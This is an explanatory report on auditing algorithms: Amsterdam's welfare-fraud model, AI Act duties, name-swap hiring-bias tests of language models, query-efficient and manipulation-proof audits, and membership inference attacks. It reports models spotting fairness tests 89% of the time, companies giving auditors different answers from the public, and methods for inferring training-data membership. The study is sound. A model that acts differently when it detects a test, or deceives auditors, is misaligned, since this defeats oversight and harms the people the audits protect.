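The city's caution about bias may be justified. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of women and 10% of men, the z-score would be 1.4, below the usual standard of 1.96. If both rates were twice as high, the z-score would be 2.1. The 22% figure alone doesn't show whether the gap was due to more than chance.

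Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why a model can pass on past data and fail in use

More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Such a mismatch can make a model much less useful even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 20% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, it makes 350 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 78% of its flags are correct. If only 70 do, it makes 49 correct flags and 186 wrong ones, so only 21% are correct.

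Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cutoff of 0.56 was too low for the pilot, which the city could have fixed by raising it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city may have corrected for a pattern peculiar to its old data, which covered only people somebody already suspected. If caseworkers had investigated foreign nationals only on strong evidence, but Dutch nationals on weaker grounds, the files would show more errors among foreign nationals even if both groups made errors equally often. A correction for that pattern could go too far with new applicants. The caseworkers' tendency to wrongly flag Dutch nationals fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, and some of the reversal may have been chance.

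Pymetrics' hiring models similarly passed a test on past players of its games and then showed adverse impact among real applicants. Amsterdam could have reduced the risk by running the corrected model on new applications for several months without acting on its flags. It had tested the first model without consequences for applicants, but it put the corrected one straight into a live pilot.

### The clients' council and the caseworkers

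The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte approved the project. But in March 2022, after three meetings, the Participation Council (an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates) advised the city to stop. Its members argued that processing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the lack of democratic control and to inputs such as year of birth.

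The city removed age and some other inputs but went ahead. This answered only part of the objection, because the council had rejected the project before the bias test produced results. Equal error rates would not have made the data processing proportionate. Members also thought the city was working on the wrong problem while recipients struggled with rising living costs, constant paperwork and official distrust. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved it because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system.

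People who worked on Smart Check replied more convincingly that caseworkers are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that by stopping the pilot, the city chose to return to a process with its own bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. This is a good reason to correct the caseworkers' bias, but it doesn't show that software should replace them. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times.

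De Zwart asked why the city did not look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amsterdam has since adopted a tool with a somewhat similar aim. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to identify which requests for municipal tax relief qualify. The tool helps only people who have already applied, but it is meant to speed up approvals rather than find suspects.

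### What the AI Act will require

Amsterdam did most of its checks voluntarily. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will make many of them compulsory for "high-risk" systems. In an example that closely matches Smart Check, the European Commission's *Essential Services* classes a tool that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk, even if a person then takes over the case.

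The act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Amsterdam built Smart Check for its own use and would have been both. The main duties are:

- **Risk management.** The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. It must test the system against measures chosen in advance, but a trial in real conditions is optional.
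- **Data checks.** The provider must examine its data for bias. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, which would have been a difficult requirement for Smart Check's training data.
- **Rights assessment.** Before first use, a public body must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work. It must send the results to a regulator. The required contents, set out in European Commission's *Article 27*, do not include consulting the people affected.

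An auditor cannot compare ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive data. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, allows providers and deployers to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access, delete the data afterwards and keep it from other parties. The last condition could obstruct outside auditors, but Amsterdam's arrangement with Lighthouse Reports suggests a solution, since the city shared only totals.

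For a welfare system, the provider itself checks whether it has met the requirements. Of the sensitive uses the act lists, such as welfare, hiring and policing, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. Under the definitions used here, assessing a system like Smart Check would be a first-party audit. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to hire an outside auditor every year. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through the regulator, so someone independent may still examine it.

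These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that introduced a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before having to comply.

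### Audits in Latin America, Africa and Asia

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, reviewed a decade of work in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 published second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems, although Latin American governments alone had at least 234 known algorithms. By comparison, a 2024 British government study counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the United Kingdom.

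The count is probably too low. The review found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, but *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) reports an audit of YouTube search in South Africa. A few missing studies would not change the review's overall findings. The review is also mostly about the work of Eticas, an auditing organisation whose foundation published it and which would benefit if more funders paid for audits.

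Its most revealing case is an unpublished audit of a Latin American model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The developers tested five possible prediction targets and chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families, because it was the easiest to predict, but many children suffer serious harm without entering one. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data included nobody that age.

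The model's advertised performance score was 0.94, which means that it would score a child who entered the programme above one who did not 94% of the time. But it missed 27% of the children who entered. Only about 3 in 1,000 children entered the programme, and the model was designed to flag the 5% of children with the highest scores. Among 100,000 children, it would therefore flag 5,000, including about 219 of the 300 who entered, so about 4% of its flags would be correct.

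Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Eticas doesn't know whether they adopted any of its recommendations. The Inter-American Development Bank did choose to publish Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. In India, officials refused Amnesty International access to a welfare system in Telangana, so Amnesty could not complete its audit.

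Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the shortage of auditors more on a lack of funded demand than on a lack of skill, and argue that auditors will appear once somebody pays for audits. They say a small number of development banks and foundations fund most of the important systems. As far as they know, no major funder requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They want funders to require it and to secure publication rights before anyone knows the results.

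The child welfare case supports calls for publication better than calls for funding. A funder had prompted that audit, and the auditors had broad access to data, but the public still learned nothing for six years. New York's experience suggests that compulsory audits can create a market without ensuring that the audits are good. The AI Act will not create much demand for independent audits of welfare systems in Europe either, because it lets providers assess their own systems.

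## Language models audited by queries alone

Auditors can test a commercial language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without being hired to do so. Anyone with an account can send the model text and read its reply, and a script can repeat this thousands of times. Some employers use such models to screen CVs, so auditors often ask the models to judge job applicants. Auditors have only black-box access, which means they can't see the model's inner workings, and they can't see the people who use it either.

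### Swapping the name on a CV

The name-swap test applies the résumé experiments in Chicago and Boston to software. The auditor sends a model the same CV twice, once under a name that suggests a Black applicant and once under a name that suggests a white applicant, and asks each time whether to interview the person. Auditors can also change a stated trait, such as pronouns, or use everyday questions instead of CVs. The two CVs can be identical except for the name because a model has no record of the first request if the auditor starts a new session, whereas a recruiter who received both would become suspicious.

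Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models from eight companies. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs in total. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview. A similar test compared men with women. The table gives the difference in interview rates, in percentage points, for five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured white applicants or men.

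| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI, 2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (Google) | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI, 2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Differences of 0.37 points or less in the table are not significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

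Each model's gap comes entirely from pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo gave an interview to only the white applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black applicant in 443, so its gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. In the other 94% of pairs, both applicants got the same answer. The gap is close to the 2.1 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large US employers.

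None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names even after the correction, by as much as 3.01 points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the 13 also favoured women, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which did so by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' adjustments to their models after the initial training reversed the bias and then reduced it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they compared the later models with only one earlier model. They also argue that a screener that favours Black applicants or women fails the requirement of equal treatment, just as the older one did.

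### Choosing applicants and setting their pay

Other researchers have also found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. But a model that favours women can still disadvantage some women or some men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés in which one of OpenAI's models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. A comparison by race alone would have obscured that result, much as the averages did for face recognition.

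Keita and colleagues asked models about pay as well as jobs. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. In one example, a human resources administrator appears as both "Mrs. Emily Walker" and "Mr. Ryan Allen", with the same career. The researchers gave every version to five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, twice, telling each model to act once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

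The male and female versions differed in wording as well as names. The female versions also contained words such as "empathetic" and the male versions words such as "decisive", because people often describe women and men in these ways. In a smaller test on 300 résumés, the researchers kept those descriptions the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male name, title and pronouns raised estimates in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where the researchers could detect an effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The headline figures therefore overstate the effect of a name alone, although real applicants' résumés may well contain such wording.

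A model can favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less, perhaps because the two tasks draw on different patterns in the training data. A salary estimate could reproduce the labour market's existing pay gap, while bias in a yes-or-no hiring decision is closer to the kind of discrimination developers train their models to avoid. Whatever the cause, an auditor who tests only one task cannot conclude that the model is fair on the other.

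### When the test affects the answer

The newest models may show much less bias in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used invented job applications, credit files and emergency patients, and asked each model to rate people one at a time, make a yes-or-no decision or rank four people together. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them but penalised some when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons to test for this pattern in hiring, lending and medicine, and none showed a significant difference after correction.

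Finding no difference means little unless the test could have detected one. The researchers therefore planted artificial gaps in some of the medical rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a gap of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With further requests, they ruled out all but a very small penalty for Black applicants in the hiring rankings, but they could not rule out similar penalties in lending or medicine.

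The order of the candidates affected their ranking at least as much as race appeared to. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 positions. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake this effect for racial bias, so auditors need to rotate the order.

Vohra and Ravikiran also gave the models four copies of the same application under four names. Every model ranked all four equally. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models identified it as a fairness test 89% of the time. Equal ranks are also the correct answer for identical applications, and the models gave equal ranks when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. This test therefore cannot show whether a model treats people equally when it has to choose between them. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications and balanced race across them, the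 models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

### What a name suggests besides race

A name that suggests a person's race can also suggest class, education or citizenship. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what impressions the names in their test gave and found that perceived social status closely followed race. They concluded that any gap is a response to everything the name conveys.

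Whether a model responds to the race or the class a name suggests affects what an auditor can predict, though the distinction hardly helps an applicant who loses an interview because her name made her seem poor. If the model responds mainly to class, a Black applicant called Emily Walker might face no penalty, while a white applicant with a name common in poor families might face one. A test with only a few names could also measure a reaction to those particular names.

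The comparison group can also be unclear. Keita and colleagues added memberships and languages to their résumés to make each background more obvious, then asked four models to identify it. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time. For most of the other white versions, they answered that they could not tell. A comparison between Black and white applicants in that study may therefore be one between a Black applicant and someone whose race is unclear from the résumé.

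A model that ignores names can still respond to other signs of race. Keita and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Hofmann and others in which text in African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. A name-swap test would not detect this bias. Like any paired test, it would also miss adverse impact, which could arise, for example, if a model marked down applicants for gaps in employment, since these may be more common among mothers.

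### Whether invented CVs predict real decisions

Invented CVs let an auditor isolate a cause, but the results may not predict how a model behaves in a real hiring system, which may also give the model the employer's instructions, company details and examples of successful applicants. In a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, simple instructions not to discriminate worked in bare test prompts but failed once the researchers added realistic context. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. That is four times the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues found with their short, uniform prompt.

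The tests also use a narrow range of material. Gao and colleagues presented each applicant as a structured list of facts and allowed a one-word answer. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each field and turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could. These choices make the results easier to compare, but an employer might make none of them. The pymetrics case showed that results can change with the applicants even when auditors test the models that employers will use. A test of a general-purpose model is further removed from practice, because the auditor has to guess how employers will use the model.

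The best evidence would come from real requests, which the developer has and outsiders usually don't.

### OpenAI's audit of its own chatbot

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a first-party audit that used real requests to examine whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. ChatGPT may receive a name when a user asks for help with an email, and it can store that name for later conversations. The audit covered six models and 66 kinds of task. The researchers generated answers to the same request for users with different names. They then used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to compare the answers without the names and judge whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype. The researchers saw the patterns GPT-4o found but did not read the private chats.

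The audit found no difference in the overall quality of answers. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases, although the rate reached about 1% for some tasks with older models. Open-ended requests such as "Write a story" produced the most stereotypes. Some differences were harder to judge. For example, stories more often had a female main character when the user had a female-sounding name.

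The 0.1% figure depends on the judgement of GPT-4o. To check that judgement, OpenAI asked people to rate answers to a set of public chats. GPT-4o agreed with them more than 90% of the time about gender, but less often about race and ethnicity, so the racial results deserve less confidence. The full paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), includes some of the sharpest disagreements. In one of them, a user asked who the fastest man alive was, and the chatbot named a comic-book hero when the user was called Holly and the sprinter Usain Bolt when the user was called Khadijah. GPT-4o rated this as a harmful stereotype with a score of 0.88, while the human raters' average was slightly below zero.

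Outsiders can't repeat the audit on the same conversations because those are private, but OpenAI published the instructions it used, so other researchers can try the method on their own prompts. OpenAI also added the test to its standard evaluations of new models. The audit is more realistic than one using an invented CV, but it measures only how ChatGPT responds to the person using it. It doesn't test how the same model would rank that person against other applicants, which is what an employer would want to know.

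### How many queries an auditor needs

An outside auditor would need many queries to find something that happens once in 1,000 replies. An auditor who saw no stereotypes in 3,000 replies could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Differences in interview rates are easier to measure, but the sample still has to be large. If an auditor sends separate applications for two groups, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

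margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications. With 1,000 applications per group and rates near 50%, this is

1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 1.96 × 0.0224 = 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points. If the auditor observes a gap of 3 points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7.4 points in one direction to 1.4 in the other. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries. A margin of 2.2 points needs about 4,000 applications per group, and a margin of 1 point needs about 19,000. Every gap in the table of five models would be too small to detect with 1,000 per group.

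The name-swap test needs fewer queries because the auditor sends the same CV under both names. Differences between CVs then cancel out, and only the pairs with different answers add uncertainty. If d is the share of such pairs, g is the gap and n is the number of pairs, the margin is

margin = 1.96 × √[(d − g²)/n].

For GPT-3.5-turbo, d was 5.8% and g was 2.12%. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error would have been about 1.5 points instead of 4.4. With the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues used, it was about 0.3. An auditor who compares real applicants cannot pair them this way, because no real person applies as both a man and a woman with everything else unchanged.

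More requests don't always add evidence. If an auditor has only 12 CVs, sending them another thousand times will measure the model's response to those 12 more precisely, but won't show how it treats other applicants. Gao and colleagues allowed for a milder form of this problem by treating the four pairs for each advertisement as related.

Comparing several groups at once can also create a gap out of noise. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues mistook such a gap for substantial bias. They divided the distance between the highest and lowest average scores of six groups by the typical difference between two runs of the same request, and got about 2.4. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so this mismatch accounted for almost all of the apparent bias. After they corrected it, a small effect remained in four of their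 hiring tests, and names that suggested white men scored lowest in all four.

### Choosing the most informative questions

An auditor can save queries by choosing each one based on the earlier answers. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret cutoff somewhere between $0 and $100,000. The auditor could first submit an application with an income of $50,000. If the lender approves it, the cutoff is lower, so the next application should have an income of $25,000. Ten applications chosen this way narrow the cutoff to a range of about $100. The auditor can then estimate each group's approval rate from data on its members' incomes, without more queries. Submitting random applications and counting the approvals in each group could take hundreds of queries.

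Yan and Zhang (2022) generalised this idea in *Active Fairness Auditing*. The auditor starts with every model the company might be using, such as all possible cutoffs, and discards those that contradict an answer. Researchers call the remaining set the version space. For each model in it, the auditor can calculate the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of a given output. Once the largest and smallest gaps are no more than 2ε apart, the auditor reports the midpoint, which cannot be wrong by more than ε.

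To choose the questions, Yan and Zhang imagine a game against an opponent who always gives the least helpful answer. If V is the set of models still possible, the number of questions needed in the worst case is

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V after answer y to question x),

and the cost is zero once the possible gaps are close enough together. The auditor picks the question x that keeps the cost lowest even if the opponent picks the worst answer y.

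The reduction in queries can be very large when the auditor needs high precision. To reach an error of ε, random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of queries by 100. For simple models that add up weighted inputs, and with well-behaved data, the number can grow in proportion to log(1/ε), so the same improvement only doubles it. But finding the best query takes an impractical amount of computing, so Yan and Zhang also designed an approximate method. Both methods require the auditor to know what type of model the company uses. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) dropped that requirement, but the number of queries it needs to measure a gap between groups again grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

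### Active auditing of a language model

Nobody could list every possible language model and cross them off one by one. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use small substitute models instead, in a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor). It works in rounds:

1. The auditor sends the language model a first batch of texts and records its scores.
2. The auditor trains two small models to reproduce those scores. One has the largest possible gap between groups and the other has the smallest, so the true gap should lie between them.
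3. The auditor finds the texts on which the two small models disagree most and sends those to the language model.
4. With the new answers, the auditor trains the small models again. The range between them narrows, and the auditor repeats the process until it is narrow enough.

The gap here is the difference in ranking accuracy between two groups. In hate speech detection, for example, ranking accuracy is the chance that the model scores a hateful comment above a harmless one, and the auditor measures it separately for comments about each group.

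Hartmann and colleagues tested the method on a hate speech classifier they had deliberately biased, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The table gives the average number of queries needed to bring the error below a target. The ordinary method took a random sample balanced between groups.

| System | Target error | BAFA | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
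| Biased hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Biased hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold reduction in queries in the first row comes from a system with an unusually large, planted gap of about 0.14, so the fivefold reduction on GPT-4.1-mini is a better guide to commercial models. That figure is also uncertain, because the number of queries that ordinary sampling needed varied widely between runs. The last row means little in practice, because the true gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were between about 0.02 and 0.045, and an auditor who guessed zero without sending any queries would have been within 0.05.

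The method saves queries but requires the auditor to train the small models repeatedly, which takes time and expensive processors, and to know in advance the right answer and the group for every text. It is most useful where queries are expensive or limited, or where an auditor wants to repeat a test after every update. A researcher with cheap access to a chatbot may find it easier to send more queries. When the small models differ greatly from the language model, as they did with GPT-4.1-mini, the range between them is a useful guide to the error but not a guarantee.

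### Audits that hold if the model changes

Even a precise estimate describes only the model that gave the answers. The company could replace it the next day with another that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions and different answers to everything else. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate would still be nearly right. In the notation of Yan and Zhang, an estimate μ̂ is manipulation-proof to within ε if

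|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h consistent with the answers seen,

where μ(h) is the gap that model h would produce.

Random sampling doesn't meet this standard. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 of a group's 2,000 applicants and finds that the tool accepts 500 of them. The estimated acceptance rate is 50%, but a model that gave the same 1,000 answers could reject all the other applicants, for a rate of 25%, or accept them all, for a rate of 75%. Such a wide range isn't possible for the lender with a single income cutoff, because once ten questions have fixed the cutoff to within about $100, every model consistent with the answers treats nearly all applicants the same way.

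Language models are much closer to the first example. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a type of model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling. When every combination of answers is possible, the auditor can't use the answer about one applicant to predict the answer about another, so it makes no difference which applicants the auditor picks.

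This is consistent with BAFA's savings. Hartmann and colleagues measured how quickly an auditor can estimate the gap in the model answering the queries, which tends to give similar texts similar scores. Godinot and colleagues asked how much a replacement model could differ from it.

A company would be unlikely to choose a replacement that accepted or rejected people arbitrarily, because customers would notice that it worked badly. This limits the proof's practical importance only partly, because Godinot and colleagues extended it to models that fit the data imperfectly and to flexible models that still perform well on new cases. In their experiments with common types of model, more flexible ones could be changed more after an audit. The proofs cover yes-or-no decisions, so they do not apply directly to a chatbot's free text, which can vary even more. Auditors can reduce the problem by testing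 again with new questions after each update, but a single certificate will always be weak evidence about later versions.

### What an auditor knows privately

An auditee might also give an auditor different answers from those it gives the public. The definition of a manipulation-proof audit does not cover this, because it assumes that the answers the auditor receives come from the model in use.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an auditor could use a private set of cases with known right answers to detect a system that gives the auditor different answers from the public. For instance, an auditor of a content moderation system could collect posts that any reasonable moderator would allow. The auditor then checks whether the system's answers are both fair and as accurate as a working product's should be. If a system that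 is normally right 90% of the time gets only 80% of the auditor's cases right, the auditor has reason to doubt that the public is getting the same answers.

Auditors have to keep their test cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if a company knows what the auditor will accept as plausible, it can always give answers that look both fair and honest. Relying on a well-known public dataset therefore doesn't protect an auditor from this kind of deception.

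Private data limits how much unfairness a company can hide, but some can still be hidden because small changes look like ordinary errors. The auditor must also decide how many errors to treat as suspicious, and a stricter limit catches more hidden unfairness but leads to more false accusations. The approach works best where people agree on the right answers. In hiring they often don't, and an auditor who treated past hiring decisions as correct would build the old recruiters' biases into the check.

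### The case for deeper access

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggested that deeper access to a model adds little to measuring a gap but helps show whether the answers are genuine, and so whether the measurement applies to the people who use the system. Godinot and colleagues hoped their proof would persuade policymakers to give regulators more than black-box access.

An auditor also needs to know how people use the model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers disclose whom they supply, or at least give outside researchers enough information to study how development decisions affect fairness. It also recommends that businesses building products on these models disclose information about their users and how they personalise answers. With such information, an auditor could test the prompt an employer actually uses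 instead of an invented one.

Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access to their models. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) explains that someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copy of it, which threatens the owner's intellectual property and may help attackers find weaknesses. Some audit methods increase these risks because they work by reconstructing the model. Companies also have reason to withhold records of real use, which contain private conversations and job applications.

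The risk of copying is a reason to design audits carefully. Ajarra and Basu propose a method that learns only how a model's answers differ between groups, and show that reconstructing the whole model from those differences can be computationally very hard. They still find a trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably. But much of what an auditor needs would not expose the model. A company could confirm which version it tested and which one the public uses, and supply decision rates by group from real use. If an auditor needs the underlying records, the company can share them under a confidentiality agreement, as pymetrics did, or let the auditor analyse them without handing them over.

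The developer of a language model may not have records of the decisions made with it. An employer or software vendor may send CVs to the model through its own product, and only that business may know which applicants it rejected. An auditor could then need the developer's help to confirm which model gave the answers, and the employer's help to find out what happened to the applicants.

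## Testing whether a model leaks personal data

A company may refuse to show an auditor its records because they contain private information, even though its model may already reveal some of that information to anyone who queries it. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit its training examples, and the weights can retain details of individual examples. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general kind of leak. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Recovering part or all of the record is a stronger attack.

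### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data but not anonymous information. In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether a finished model always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to disclose it.

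A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use, so a public chatbot may need tougher testing than a model that only a company's employees can reach. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice cannot be anonymous.

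The developer has to supply the evidence, and the EDPB wants regulators to look at how it chose and filtered its data, who tested the model, how, and what they found. The tests could include membership inference and attempts to make the model reproduce its training text. If the documents don't show that the developer took effective measures, a regulator can conclude that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability rule, even if nobody has demonstrated a leak.

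The test result can change a company's legal position. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully but the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. If the model still contains personal data, a business that deploys it should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

### Was a person's record in the training data?

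*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the test to machine learning. Membership in the training data can alone be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns that the neighbour has the disease.

Membership inference measures only the extra risk to the people whose records the developer used, not what the model reveals about people in general. No useful model can avoid revealing something about people in general. For example, a medical model might show that a visible trait predicts a genetic illness. Anyone could then guess that a person with the trait has the illness, whether or not that person's record was in the data.

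The test works because models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on. Training fits a model to those examples, including quirks that don't recur in other people's data. A model might give the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99 for a patient in the training data and 0.80 for a similar patient outside it. The difference is usually larger in a model that overfits, meaning it performs much better on its training data than on new cases.

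The auditor needs the person's full record, including the correct answer for it, and needs to see the probabilities the model assigns. The auditor also has to find out what the model's outputs look like for seen and unseen records. Shokri and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They trained several "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data similar to its training data.
2. They knew which records each shadow model had seen, so they could train another program to distinguish outputs for seen records from outputs for unseen ones.
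3. They queried the real model with a record and gave the output to that program, which classified the record as in or out.

The researchers tried this on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, without knowing what type of model either company used. On retail purchase records, the median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained the shadow models only on artificial data, accuracy against Google's models was still 90%. On Texas hospital records, accuracy was above 70%.

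### Few false alarms matter more than a good average

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that average accuracy is the wrong way to measure these attacks. They compared two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy.

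They found the same problem in a real test that classified a record as a member of the training data if the model's error on it was low. The test was 60% accurate on an image classifier, but among the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at recognising images that were not in the training data, which does not threaten the privacy of people whose images were used for training.

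Researchers report the true positive rate (the share of training records the test identifies) at a very low false positive rate (the share of other records it wrongly identifies), such as 0.1%. Suppose a hospital trained a model on the records of 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents. A test with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 500 patients and 9,900 other people, so under 5% of the people it flagged would be patients. A test with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag only 50 patients, but also only about 10 other people, so about 83% of the people it flagged would be patients.

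Carlini and colleagues also built a stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack. Some records are easy for any model, so high confidence on them is weak evidence of membership. The attacker trains many models, some with the record in question and some without, and notes each model's loss on it, a measure of error. The attacker then calculates

ratio = p(observed loss | record in training data) / p(observed loss | record not in training data),

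where p is how likely the target model's loss would be in each case. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the developer used the record. At low false positive rates, this attack succeeded ten times as often as earlier ones.

### Language models and faulty test sets

To measure how well a membership test works on a language model, researchers need texts they know the model was trained on and similar texts they know it wasn't. Many developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have often relied on dates instead. WikiMIA, a popular test set, counts Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

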